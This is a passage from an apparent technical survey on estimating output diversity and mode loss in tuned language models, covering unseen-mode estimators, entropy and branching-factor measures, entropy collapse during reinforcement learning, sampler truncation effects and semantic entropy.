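| None | 5% | 1 | 1 |
| One, appearing once | 15% | 2 | 2 |
| Two, once each | 20% | 3 | 4.0 |
| Three, once each | 16% | 4 | 7.0 |
| Two once each and one twice | 8% | 4 | 6.0 |
| Four, once each | 8% | 5 | 10.9 |
| Five, once each | 3% | 6 | 15.9 |

The estimate for Model A is below 5 in just over half of all runs, so in a single comparison Model B would still usually appear to have more modes. Drawing 1,000 samples solves the problem in this example, since they include 9.7 of Model A's plots on average.

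Rajaraman and colleagues studied a version of the estimate that adds one to f₂ to avoid dividing by zero. Their guarantees assume every mode has a probability of at least 1/k. When the sample is much smaller than k, the estimate's worst-case error is close to that of counting the modes seen. The estimate becomes much better than counting only once the sample is larger than k.

The estimate can also leave out modes that are far too rare to appear twice. Suppose Model A had another 1,000 plots with a combined probability of 0.001. The true number of plots would be 1,010, but the estimate from the average counts would be about 11.

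Errors in grouping can also make the estimate too high. Chiu and Chao explain that in DNA surveys of microbes, a misread sequence can look like a new species that appears only once, called a singleton. Such errors can raise singletons above 60% of all the species in a sample. The same can happen in language-model studies if a program mistakes an odd paraphrase for a new mode. If it mislabelled three of Model B's 100 stories as three new plots, Chao's estimate would rise from 5 to 11. Chiu and Chao recommend replacing a suspicious singleton count with an estimate based on the numbers of species seen two, three and four times. Singletons among language-model outputs are also usually few enough for someone to read and check.

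### Predicting what a larger sample would show

An experimenter can ask how many new modes another round of sampling would find, instead of how many exist. The question goes back to the naturalist Corbet, who spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya in the early 1940s. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on, and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species two more years would bring. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2016) retell the story in *Estimating the number of unseen species* and answer the question with a formula that Good and Toulmin published in 1956, which gives 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … = 75.

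If the new sample is t times as large as the old one, the Good–Toulmin estimate is

new modes ≈ t f₁ − t² f₂ + t³ f₃ − …

where f₃ is the number of modes seen three times, and so on. A mode with an average count of λ is absent from the first sample with probability e^−λ, and then appears in the second with probability 1 − e^(−tλ). Expanding the second expression as a power series produces terms that match the expected values of f₁, f₂ and the rest, with alternating signs.

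The estimate works well up to t = 1, which means doubling the total amount of data. Beyond that, the powers of t can become very large. For example, Model A's dominant plot appears about 97 times in 100 samples. At t = 1, this plot adds one to the estimate if its count is odd and subtracts one if it is even, which is already a large effect when the right answer is 1.8. At t = 2, it contributes plus or minus about 10²⁹.

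Orlitsky and colleagues stabilize the series by cutting it off at a random term and averaging over the possible cutoffs, which gives the later terms much less weight. They prove that the smoothed estimate's error stays small relative to the number of new samples for t up to a constant multiple of log n, and that no method can extrapolate further for every distribution. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6 and that of a million is 13.8, so collecting 10,000 times as much data only triples how far the method can extrapolate, as a multiple of the sample size.

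### Comparing models at equal coverage

Larger samples show more modes, so a fair comparison has to correct for sample size. The traditional method, rarefaction, calculates how many modes would remain on average if the larger sample were cut down to the size of the smaller one. Wright and colleagues use rarefaction to compare the claims in different models' outputs.

Comparing samples of equal size isn't always fair, because 100 samples cover nearly all of Model B's distribution but much less of Model A's. Model B produces more distinct plots on average below about 176 samples, and Model A produces more above that. An alternative is coverage-based rarefaction, which compares samples that cover the same share of each distribution. *On species richness and rarefaction* credits Chao and Jost with formalising this method.

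At 99% coverage, Model A needs about 330 samples and shows 7 plots, while Model B needs about 21 and shows almost 5, so the ranking is now correct. But at 97% coverage, Model A needs only three samples because its dominant plot has a probability of 0.97, and those three usually show only that plot. Model B shows 4.9 plots at the same coverage. Equal coverage therefore makes the comparison fairer but can still miss rare modes, and the choice of coverage level matters as much as the choice of threshold in a definition of support loss.

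Chiu and Chao suggest plotting diversity against both sample size and coverage, for Hill numbers of several orders. They also point out that if two communities' Hill numbers cross as the order changes, as with Models A and B, neither community is more diverse overall.

### Repeats are easier to measure than absences

The Hill number of order 2 is one divided by the chance that two samples fall into the same mode. An experimenter can estimate that chance by comparing every pair of outputs and counting the matches. A sample of 100 outputs contains 4,950 pairs, which is why this method works well with small samples. If a model had 1,000 equally likely modes, about five of those pairs would match, and the estimate would be around 1,000 with an error of roughly 45%.

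*Estimating Renyi Entropy of Discrete Distributions* (Acharya, Orlitsky and colleagues, 2014) examines how many samples it takes to estimate Rényi entropy of each order when there are at most k modes. Rényi entropy of order q is the logarithm of the Hill number of order q. At order 2, the number of samples grows only with the square root of k, so a hundred times as many modes require ten times as many samples. Order 1, which is Shannon entropy, requires a number proportional to k/log k. Orders below 1 require roughly k^(1/q), which rises without limit as q approaches zero.

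*Settling the Sample Complexity of Rényi Entropy Estimation* (Wang, 2026) closed the remaining gaps for non-integer orders. The table combines these results with a bound for order 0, discussed below, to show the growth rates for 10,000 modes. The figures omit constant factors and the effect of the desired accuracy, so only their relative sizes are meaningful.

| Order of the Hill number | Growth rate | Rough scale for 10,000 modes |
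|---|---|---|
| 2 | √k | 100 |
| 1 | k/log k | 1,100 |
| 1/2 | k²/log k | 11 million |
| 0, if every mode has a probability of at least 1/k | k/log k | 1,100 |
| 0, with no minimum probability | no finite number is enough | – |

Entropies of higher order do not always take fewer samples to estimate. *Tight Sample Bounds for Rényi and Min-Entropy Estimation* (2026) proves that estimating the entropy of infinite order, which depends only on the most probable mode, takes a number of samples proportional to k log k in the worst case. If one plot has a probability of 0.97, a few dozen samples are enough for a good estimate, but finding out whether one of 10,000 almost equally likely modes stands out takes far more.

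#### The birthday test

Before language models made mode collapse a common topic, researchers looked for it in image generators by checking for duplicates. In a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, and duplicates generally become likely once the sample size is around the square root of the number of equally likely possibilities. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, turned this into a test. They generated a batch of images, used a program to pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and checked those by eye for duplicates. If batches of s images often contained a duplicate, they estimated that the generator could produce about s² distinct images.

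Of several generators trained on just over 200,000 celebrity photographs, two produced duplicates at least half the time in batches of about 400 faces, which suggested fewer than 160,000 distinct faces. A third, ALI, needed batches of 1,000 to do so as often, which suggested about a million. Another generator, trained on small pictures of ten kinds of object, needed batches of 500 to repeat an aeroplane but only 50 to repeat a car or a frog.

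The test assumes that no image is much more likely than the rest. Arora and Zhang give the example of a generator that produces one image 10% of the time and spreads the remaining probability over a huge number of others. A sample of 20 images would often contain duplicates despite the generator's enormous support. Similarly, 43 of 900 outputs from a generator of bedroom pictures shared the same corrupted noise pattern. The closest pairs were corrupted images, while the closest clean pairs didn't look alike.

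In their proof, Arora and Zhang measure the distribution's evenness with a quantity equal to its Hill number of order 2. Their test is a sound way to estimate that number but a poor way to estimate support size. It would find a duplicate in Model A's first two stories 94% of the time and would then suggest about four plots. Deleting all nine rare plots would only change Model A's Hill number of order 2 from 1.06 to 1. This number is easy to estimate largely because the rare modes, which are hard to find, barely affect it.

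#### Why entropy comes out too low

The obvious estimate of Shannon entropy uses each mode's share of the sample as its probability. This estimate is too low on average, because unseen modes contribute nothing and their probability is assigned to the modes that were seen. For Model A at 100 samples, the average estimate is 0.16 and the true entropy is 0.20.

The error can be much worse for a diverse model. A sample of 100 can't contain more than 100 modes, so the estimated effective number of modes can't exceed 100 even if the model has 1,000 equally likely ones. A base model is usually more diverse than its tuned version, so its diversity is underestimated by more, and tuning seems to narrow the model's output less than it really does.

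Hashino and Tsukuda (2026), in *Estimating the Shannon Entropy Using the Pitman-Yor Process*, note that two common corrections, the Miller–Madow and Chao–Shen estimators, tend to perform poorly when the sample is too small relative to the number of classes. Their method fills in the unseen part with a model of infinitely many classes whose probabilities gradually decline. It worked well in their simulations, particularly with many classes. But when most of the entropy lies in modes that the sample doesn't contain, the estimate has to depend heavily on the assumed pattern of decline.

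#### Why support is the hardest

Support size is harder still, because a distribution can have any number of modes too rare to show up in the samples. Wu and Yang (2015), in *Chebyshev polynomials, moment matching, and optimal estimation of the unseen*, therefore assume that every mode has a probability of either zero or at least 1/k. Under this assumption, counting the observed modes works with more than about k log k samples. Between k/log k and k log k samples, counting misses many modes, but a more elaborate formula can still estimate the total. Below k/log k, no method is reliable for every distribution.

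If a model has k equally likely modes, each has probability 1/k, which equals the threshold of 0.000366 when k is about 2,700. With that many modes, 8,192 samples would miss about 5% of them, or roughly 135. Seeing every mode with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 samples.

The assumption of a minimum probability is false for language models, because a softmax gives every output some probability, however small. An experimenter can count only modes above 0.000366, but modes just below this threshold still appear in the sample and add to the singletons. The guarantees therefore don't apply directly to empirical support. For a specific list of modes, it is safer to estimate each one's frequency and report the uncertainty.

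### How many theorems a language model knows

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied smoothed Good–Toulmin estimation, which they call smoothed Good–Turing, to nine chat models. They asked each model 30,000 times to name 20 mathematical theorems, at temperature 1 and without top-p truncation. They checked the answers against Wikipedia, MathSciNet and ProofWiki, and treated two names as the same theorem if both led to the same page. They used the number of theorems that appeared once, twice and so on to predict how many new ones 100 times as many queries would produce.

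| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Share seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-V3-70B-instruct | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% |
| ChatGPT-3.5-turbo-chat | 868 | 1,064 | 82% |
| ChatGPT-4o-chat | 702 | 1,189 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-instruct | 444 | 1,162 | 38% |
| Gemini-1.5-flash | 100 | 515 | 19% |

ChatGPT-3.5 named more theorems than ChatGPT-4o, but ChatGPT-4o has the higher estimated total. As with Models A and B, the order reverses because a larger share of the theorems ChatGPT-4o named had appeared only rarely, which suggests that further sampling would find more.

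To test the estimates, Li and colleagues hid part of the data and predicted how many new theorems it contained. The predictions were close, but the hidden part was at most three times the size of the visible part, while the headline totals extrapolate by a factor of 100. With 600,000 requested theorems, the natural logarithm of the sample size is only 13.3, so Orlitsky and colleagues' worst-case guarantee gives little support for extrapolating that far. The 20 theorems in one answer are also not independent samples, because a model is unlikely to name the same theorem twice in one list.

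The researchers also measured diversity on open-ended prompts, asking each model 1,000 times for a possible use of language models and 1,000 times for a job it might dream of having. They then grouped answers with similar embeddings. On the first prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave 696 distinct answers out of an estimated total of 3,013, while DeepSeek-V3 gave 17 out of an estimated 48. For seven of the nine models, the distinct answers seen made up between 21% and 24% of the estimated total on both prompts.

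Li and colleagues interpret the similar shares across models as a common tendency to express only a modest part of what the models could produce, but the formula may be partly responsible. They used only the counts of modes seen up to 6, 8 or 10 times, choosing the cutoff by cross-validation. If every answer in a sample were a different mode, the data would set no upper limit on the number of unseen modes. The formula would still predict only 5.8 unseen modes per seen mode with a cutoff of 6, and 9.5 with a cutoff of 10. Similar cutoffs and sparse data could therefore produce similar shares across models.

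Lowering the temperature to 0.7 or applying top-p truncation at 0.9 reduced both the number of theorems seen and the estimated total, since an estimate of unseen modes can't include modes that the sampler has removed.

All nine models were instruction-tuned or commercial chat models. The study didn't include their base versions, so its totals can't show whether tuning removed any theorems. Testing base models with the same procedure would be difficult because they are worse at following a request for a list, and a theorem could be missing from the count simply because the output went off topic.

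## What the model's own token probabilities show

Anyone with a model's weights can feed it a piece of text and read off the probability of every possible next token, including tokens too unlikely to appear in a million samples. Researchers can use these probabilities to calculate how narrow the model's choices are at each step and how likely it is to write a particular answer. The probability of a mode is harder to calculate because a mode contains many strings.

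### From one token to a whole output

The entropy formula for modes also works for next tokens. In the fruit example, with probabilities of 0.88 for "apple" and 0.12 for "pear", the entropy is 0.37. Token-level entropy is the next-token entropy averaged over the positions in a model's outputs.

To get the entropy of whole outputs, start with an output of two tokens. Its probability is the first token's probability times the second's, given the first. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum, and averaging over the model's outputs gives

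H(output) = H(first token) + average H(second token, given the first)

By the chain rule, sequence entropy is the sum of the average next-token entropies at all positions. Dividing this sum by the number of tokens gives a token-level average. Training software often averages within each output first and then across outputs, so a short output counts as much as a long one. Multiplying the resulting average by the average output length doesn't always give the sequence entropy.

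The same rule can divide sequence entropy by mode. Since each output belongs to exactly one mode,

H(output) = H(mode) + average H(output, given its mode)

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) uses this split to separate a model's choice of solution strategy from its choice of wording. For long outputs, wording usually contributes far more to the total entropy. Suppose each story has 200 tokens, the first token determines the plot, and each of the others has an entropy of 0.5 whatever the plot.

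| | Entropy of the plot | Entropy of the whole story | Token-level entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.30 | 101.8 | 0.509 |
| Model A | 0.20 | 99.7 | 0.499 |
| Model B | 1.61 | 101.1 | 0.506 |
| Base model's plots, more uniform wording (0.1 per token) | 2.30 | 22.2 | 0.111 |

Model A writes the same plot 97% of the time, but its token-level entropy is only 2% below the base model's. Token-level entropy is 78% below the base model's for the model in the last row, which has lost only variety of wording. Token-level entropy and the entropy of the modes can also move in opposite directions.

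### The branching factor

Writing a text one token at a time is like following a path through a tree that branches at every token. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure how bushy this tree is with the branching factor:

B = exp(H(output) / N)

where N is the number of tokens. A tree with B equally likely branches at each of N steps has B^N complete paths, and its entropy equals the model's. The branching factor is therefore an effective number of next tokens, in the same way that e^H is an effective number of modes. For the stories above it is 1.66 for the base model and 1.65 for Model A.

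Yang and colleagues estimate entropy by averaging over sampled outputs, because there are too many possible outputs to sum over. For short outputs, they calculate the entropy of the full next-token distribution at each position. This uses too much memory for long outputs, so there they use only the probabilities of the sampled tokens and divide the output's negative log-probability by its length.

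The shortcut works because a drawn token's negative log-probability equals, on average, the entropy at that position. The differences between the two are uncorrelated across positions, so the sum of N differences grows roughly with the square root of N, and their average shrinks towards zero as N increases.

With few tokens, the shortcut usually underestimates the entropy. For example, the single token that decides Model A's plot has a true entropy of 0.20. In 74% of runs of ten samples, every sample has the dominant plot and the estimate is −ln 0.97, or 0.03. In the other runs, at least one sample has a rare plot, with a negative log-probability of 5.7, and the estimate is 0.6 or more. The estimate is correct when averaged over many runs, but computing the entropy from the token's full distribution gives 0.20 without any sampling.

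Yang and colleagues found that the estimated entropy of a tuned Llama model rose steadily as they increased the number of samples from 4 to 64, and they advise treating their branching factors as lower bounds. They describe the log-likelihood shortcut as a way around this problem, but it averages the same quantity as the naive method they warn against. Its protection comes from the large number of tokens in a long output. The ratio of a base model's branching factor to its tuned version's is more reliable than either figure alone. Comparing different model families is risky because a tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces changes the branching factor.

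### Llama models before and after tuning

Yang and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of Meta's open Llama-2 and Llama-3 models, at sizes from 8 to 70 billion parameters. The five tasks were answering multiple-choice questions, writing without using certain words, continuing news articles, continuing stories, and continuing strings of random tokens. They drew 50 outputs per prompt at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9.

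Tuning typically divided the branching factor by two to five. The reduction was often larger at the start of the output, with a fall from about 12 before tuning to about 1.2 after. A branching factor of 1.2 leaves very little variation in how the output begins. Part of the reduction may come from the prompts, since the researchers used the official chat format for the tuned models.

The branching factor also tended to fall as the output got longer, in both base and tuned models. When the researchers replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of an output with random ones and let the model continue, the branching factor jumped and then generally fell again. So a model becomes more predictable as it builds on its own text, with or without tuning. Tuning lowers the branching factor's starting level and steepens its early fall. If a tuned model writes longer answers than its base model, a plain average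 over all positions will make tuning look more restrictive than it is.

The tuning stage that lowered the branching factor most varied between models. In one set of published checkpoints, supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor for stories from 4.05 to 2.35, and two kinds of preference tuning each lowered it only slightly more, to 2.17. In OLMo-2, another open model family, supervised fine-tuning caused the larger drop at 7 billion parameters, and preference tuning did at 13 billion.

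#### Does tuning only choose the opening?

Yang and colleagues suspected that a base model already contains low-entropy continuations, and that tuning mostly steers it toward them with opening words such as "Sure". They tested this by letting the Llama-3-70B base model write answers, with the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplying one word whenever the base model's most likely next token had a low probability. Most of these interventions came early in the answer, and the base model's branching factor then dropped quickly on general instructions and more slowly on multiple-choice questions.

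This is good evidence that narrow continuations exist in the base model, but weaker evidence that tuning only selects them. The helper supplied words exactly where the base model was least certain, so any word that resolved the uncertainty might have caused some narrowing. Letting the base model sample those words itself would be a useful control. A more direct test would compare the base and tuned models' probabilities for every token after the same opening. If tuning only chooses the opening, these probabilities should be nearly the same.

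The experiment also doesn't show what happened to the wider paths. A tuned model that begins with "Sure" 99.9% of the time might still write all ten plots after some other opening, or it might write the same plot after every opening. Its branching factor would be low in both cases.

### Entropy during reinforcement learning

Training software can record token-level entropy at every step of reinforcement learning. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code, without a KL penalty. Entropy fell sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps.

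They found that one curve fitted the relation between accuracy R and token-level entropy H in all their runs:

R = b − a × e^H

where a and b depend on the model and the training data. Since e^H is roughly a branching factor, accuracy rises in a straight line as the effective number of next tokens falls. When entropy runs out, e^H equals 1 and accuracy stops at b − a. A curve fitted to the first 36 steps of training predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

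Cui and colleagues explain the fall with a formula for small changes in the scores that go into the softmax:

change in entropy ≈ −covariance(log-probability of a token, change in its score)

If training raises the scores of tokens that were already likely, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. If it raises the scores of unlikely tokens, entropy rises. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.325. Adding 0.1 to the likely token's score lowers the entropy to 0.306, while adding 0.1 to the unlikely token's score instead raises it to 0.345. A fairly capable model is usually right when it is confident, so rewards mostly raise the scores of likely tokens. Yu and colleagues later tested the formula on 44 pairs of successive checkpoints and found that it predicted the direction of the change in 42 of them.

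#### What later work changed

The curve describes a particular way of training. Cui and colleagues warned that other models and training data had shown different patterns, and they proposed two methods that limit updates from the tokens with the highest covariance. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for their training software, one of these methods kept entropy more than ten times higher than the level at which it plateaued under ordinary GRPO. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was also higher than with GRPO, at 40.6% versus 38.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 52.2% versus 45.8% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

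Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, held entropy near its starting value with a bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell too low. Accuracy on a mathematics competition still rose and ended higher than in the run where entropy collapsed. Across benchmarks, the correlation between entropy and average accuracy during training ranged from −0.89 on a coding test to 0.63 on a test of following instructions.

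Some of the fall in entropy has little to do with which answers are good. GRPO usually includes clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability relative to its old value. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded answers at random, with even odds. The covariance formula then predicts no change in entropy, because the reward is unrelated to the token's probability. But the formula leaves out clipping, which the researchers found lowers entropy by itself. Jin and colleagues made entropy rise during training by relaxing only the upper limit, which lets unlikely tokens gain more probability in each update.

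Entropy can also rise before it falls. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.1 and a single wrong answer 0.9. As training shifts probability to the right answer, entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.69, where the two are equally likely, and then falls towards zero. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves a general version of this for the exponential reweighting that the theory of reward optimisation predicts. The same reweighting model yields a family of curves, b − R = a × e^(H/κ), where κ depends on how many strategies perform almost as well as the best one. Cui and colleagues' curve is the case κ = 1.

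#### Which uncertainty disappears

Entropy usually falls during an RLVR run, whether the run removes only wrong answers or all but one of the right ones. Yu and colleagues tried to separate these cases by training Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with six different algorithms. Among outputs for the same questions, incorrect ones had higher token-level entropy than correct ones at all 12 endpoints, and the difference was clear at ten. Replacing wrong answers with right ones would therefore tend to lower average entropy even if the correct outputs stayed as varied as before.

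The study also grouped valid solutions by strategy and calculated the effective number of strategies before and after training. One algorithm, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, but its models kept 84% and 86% of their effective number of strategies. The other algorithms kept between 89% and almost 100%. These percentages can understate the loss of diversity, because an effective number can't fall below 1. If a problem started with 1.2 effective strategies, losing every alternative would still leave 83%. The study also used one training run per setting and relied on a language model to judge which solutions were valid.

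High entropy does not prove that modes have survived either. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) reports that a simple entropy bonus often caused an "entropy explosion", in which the model wrote disordered text.

Low entropy can still be a sign that a model will collapse in later training. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) started from checkpoints with different amounts of supervised fine-tuning, all of which solved 90% to 93% of problems within 64 attempts. In one checkpoint, which had gone through its fine-tuning data 5.8 times, low entropy led to collapse under GRPO. Its success rate within ten attempts fell from 53% at step 50 to 18% at step 200.

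### Scoring a known answer

An experimenter can measure how likely a model is to give a particular answer without waiting for the model to produce it. They feed the model the prompt followed by the answer, then add up the log probabilities of the answer's tokens. This takes one pass through the model, whether the answer's probability is one in two or one in a trillion. Repeating the calculation with the base model shows how much tuning has changed the probability of that exact string.

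Measuring how training changes an answer's probability requires scoring the same string before and after. Jin and colleagues compared log-probabilities before and after GRPO, but on responses that each model had generated itself. Both correct and incorrect responses became more probable per token, and the gap between them narrowed. This shows growing overconfidence, but not how the probability of any particular answer changed.

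Even with fixed strings, a string's score is only a lower bound on the probability of its mode, because the mode's probability is the sum over all the strings that express it. If a tuned model gives "The answer is 42" a probability of 0.02, the mode 42 has at least that probability. This is well above the threshold of 0.000366, so the mode has survived. A score of one in a billion wouldn't prove that the mode has gone, because the model may now usually write "It comes to 42" instead.

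Adding the scores of more wordings raises the bound. A program can list nearly all the wordings of a short answer in a fixed format, but when an answer follows a long chain of reasoning, the sum would have to include every chain that leads to it. Perplexity, which expresses the score per token, makes chains of different lengths comparable but doesn't remove the need to sum over them.

#### Reweighting the base model's samples

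A base model can supply the missing wordings. Let a(y) be its probability for an output and q(y) the tuned model's. Draw n outputs from the base model, keep those that belong to the mode, and calculate

tuned probability of the mode ≈ (1/n) × sum of q(y)/a(y) over the outputs kept

Each ratio corrects for how much more or less often the tuned model would have written that output. This method is called importance sampling. Suppose a plot has a probability of 0.1 in the base model and one in a million in the tuned model, and that tuning has reduced the probability of all its wordings by the same factor. Among 1,000 base samples, about 100 have this plot, each with a ratio of 0.00001, so the estimate is one in a million. Sampling the tuned model directly would take about three million outputs to have a good chance of seeing the plot at least once.

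The method fails when the ratios are very uneven. Chen and colleagues note that importance sampling can have a large variance when two models diverge, and long outputs make this worse because the token ratios are multiplied together. If the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.3, the logarithm of the whole output's ratio has a standard deviation of 4.2 after 200 tokens. If these logarithms are normally distributed, a typical output's ratio is about 8,000 times smaller than the mean, and about 66 million samples would provide only as much information as one evenly weighted sample. Most estimates would be far too low, so a mode that survived tuning would appear to be lost.

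The same thing happens if the tuned model expresses the mode in a style that the base model almost never uses. One check is to average the ratios over all the base samples, whatever their mode. The average should be close to 1, and a much lower value means the base samples lack the outputs the tuned model prefers. Drawing half the samples from each model also helps, because dividing q(y) by the average of the two models' probabilities then keeps every ratio at or below 2.

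### Zeros that come from the sampler

Anyone reporting these calculations needs to specify which probabilities they used, because top-p truncation replaces some of the model's small probabilities with exact zeros. The table shows the effect of truncation at a single token that decides the plot.

| Top-p | Plots left in the base model | Plots left in Model A | Plots left in Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
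| 0.90 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.98 | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| 1 (no truncation) | 10 | 10 | 5 |

Truncating at 0.95 leaves Model A with only one plot. This is a literal loss of support, but changing one setting would reverse it. Truncation also lowers Model A's entropy at this token from 0.20 to zero, so a branching factor calculated after truncation, like Yang and colleagues', can't detect the rare plots.

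Lowering the temperature has a similar effect, but it doesn't reduce any probability to zero. At 0.6, the temperature Wu and colleagues used, the probability of each of Model A's rare plots falls from 0.0033 to 0.00008, which is below their threshold. The base model's ten plots are equally likely, so their probabilities don't change.

Real outputs contain many points where the text could branch. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that words which guide or connect steps of reasoning, such as "first", "because" and "however", have higher entropy than other words. Truncation applies at every token, including these. If top-p sampling at 0.95 discarded the full 5% at each of 200 tokens, the strings it could still produce would account for only 0.0035% of the model's original probability.

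Temperature and truncation settings can change how two models compare. On science questions at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9, Yang and colleagues measured accuracies of 78.0% for the Llama-3-70B base model and 78.5% for its tuned version. At temperature 1 without truncation, the accuracies were 63.5% and 75.9%. A smaller tuned model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fell from 63.0% to 50.5%, so tuning doesn't always make a model insensitive to these settings. A study of lost modes therefore has to report its temperature and truncation settings, and whether it calculated entropies and scores before or after applying them. Ideally, it also repeats the comparison without truncation.

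Truncation during training can have more lasting effects. Yu and colleagues sampled eight training outputs per prompt at top-p 0.95. If the sampler excludes every token sequence that leads to a correct answer, training can never reward that answer, even if the model's probability for it is still well above the threshold.

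## What appears when samples are grouped by meaning

A model's token probabilities reflect both what it answers and how it words the answer. To separate the two, researchers sample several outputs for one prompt, group those that mean the same thing, and measure how evenly the outputs are spread across the groups.

### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced the best-known version of this method, semantic entropy, to find out when a model's answers are unreliable. It has four steps:

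1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, so that anyone who accepts one must accept the other. A small language model trained to recognise entailment makes this judgement. It reads the question along with the answers, because the bare word "Paris" entails nothing.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group.
4. Calculate the entropy of these totals.

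In their example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. All three differ in meaning, so the entropy is 0.94 with or without grouping by meaning. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy of the strings is still 0.94. But the two Paris answers now form one group with probability 0.9, "London" forms another with 0.1, and the semantic entropy is 0.33.

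*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) added a version that doesn't need access to the model's probabilities. It replaces step 3 with a count, so a group containing seven of ten answers gets a probability of 0.7. It worked about as well as the original in the paper's tests.

The count is also safer for studying modes. Step 3 adds up the probabilities of only the strings that appear in the sample. That is nearly enough when answers are a word or two long, but a model can word the same plot in countless ways, so 20 sampled stories contain almost none of that plot's probability. The 2023 formula, as printed, also averages the groups' negative log-probabilities with equal weight, which gives 1.20 instead of 0.33 for groups with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Farquhar and colleagues correct this by weighting each group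 by its probability.

#### Meaning and wording

By the chain rule, sequence entropy is the semantic entropy plus the average entropy of the wording within a meaning.

In the Paris example, the model answers "Paris" 90% of the time. When it does, it uses one of two wordings, with probabilities of 5/9 and 4/9. The entropy of that choice is 0.687, so wording contributes 0.9 × 0.687 = 0.618 to the sequence entropy. Adding the semantic entropy of 0.325 gives the full sequence entropy of 0.943.

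The two quantities can rank models in opposite orders:

| | Sequence entropy | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Five equally likely meanings, one wording each | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| One meaning, 100 equally likely wordings | 4.61 | 0 |

The second model gives the same answer every time in different words, yet its effective number of outputs by sequence entropy is 100, compared with only five for the first model.

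#### A tool built for another purpose

Farquhar and colleagues wanted to detect confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that are also arbitrary, in that another random seed would produce a different one. They sampled ten answers per question and tested how well entropy separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of model and task, and ordinary entropy averaged 0.691. Kuhn and colleagues had found the same pattern by counting the distinct meanings among ten answers to each trivia question. The average was 1.89 when the model answered correctly and 3.89 when it answered incorrectly.

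High semantic entropy on a factual question suggests that the model is guessing, but on a request for a story it may reflect the variety the user wants. The statistic does not distinguish between these cases, which affects most of the studies that have adopted it.

The sampling settings don't carry over well either. Kuhn and colleagues predicted errors best at a temperature of 0.5, and Farquhar and colleagues sampled with top-p truncation at 0.9, which can remove rare modes such as Model A's minor plots.

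### Mathematics answers before and after RLVR

A program can group mathematics outputs by their final answers, without an entailment judge. Wu and colleagues did this with 32 outputs per problem on five problem sets. They calculated answer-level entropy from the share of outputs ending in each answer, counting all unfinished outputs as one extra answer. They also calculated token-level entropy. The table gives averages over the five sets, before and after RLVR.

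| Tuned model | Starting model | Accuracy | Token-level entropy | Answer-level entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | DeepSeek-1.5B | 54.5% to 65.4% | 0.44 to 0.52 | 1.30 to 0.66 |
| AceReason-7B | DeepSeek-7B | 69.2% to 75.2% | 0.37 to 0.23 | 0.75 to 0.50 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | DeepSeek-7B | 69.2% to 74.7% | 0.37 to 0.16 | 0.75 to 0.54 |
| AceReason-14B | DeepSeek-14B | 75.4% to 79.6% | 0.33 to 0.14 | 0.54 to 0.38 |
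| DAPO-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 43.0% to 61.3% | 0.18 to 0.29 | 1.61 to 0.61 |

(Only Qwen2.5-32B is a base model in the strict sense. The DeepSeek starting models had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's reasoning, so those rows show what RLVR added to earlier tuning.)

Answer-level entropy fell in all five tuned models. Token-level entropy rose in two of them and fell in the other three, so it did not reliably show whether answer-level entropy had risen or fallen.

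Token-level entropy can also rank two tuned models wrongly. AceReason-7B and Skywork-OR1-7B both started from DeepSeek-7B. Skywork has the lower token-level entropy, 0.16 against 0.23, but the higher answer-level entropy, 0.54 against 0.50. The answer-level difference is small, but Skywork is higher on all five problem sets.

Sequence entropy and answer entropy can easily diverge because the final answer accounts for less than 1% of sequence entropy in every model. The rest is variation in the reasoning and its wording. Multiplying token-level entropy by average output length gives a rough sequence entropy of about 260 for Qwen2.5-32B, whose outputs averaged 1,426 tokens, and about 1,450 for DAPO-32B, whose outputs averaged 4,989. Sequence entropy therefore rose more than fivefold, while the entropy of the answers fell by more than half. ProRL's outputs became less predictable per token but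 also much shorter, so its sequence entropy fell from about 4,600 to 3,400.

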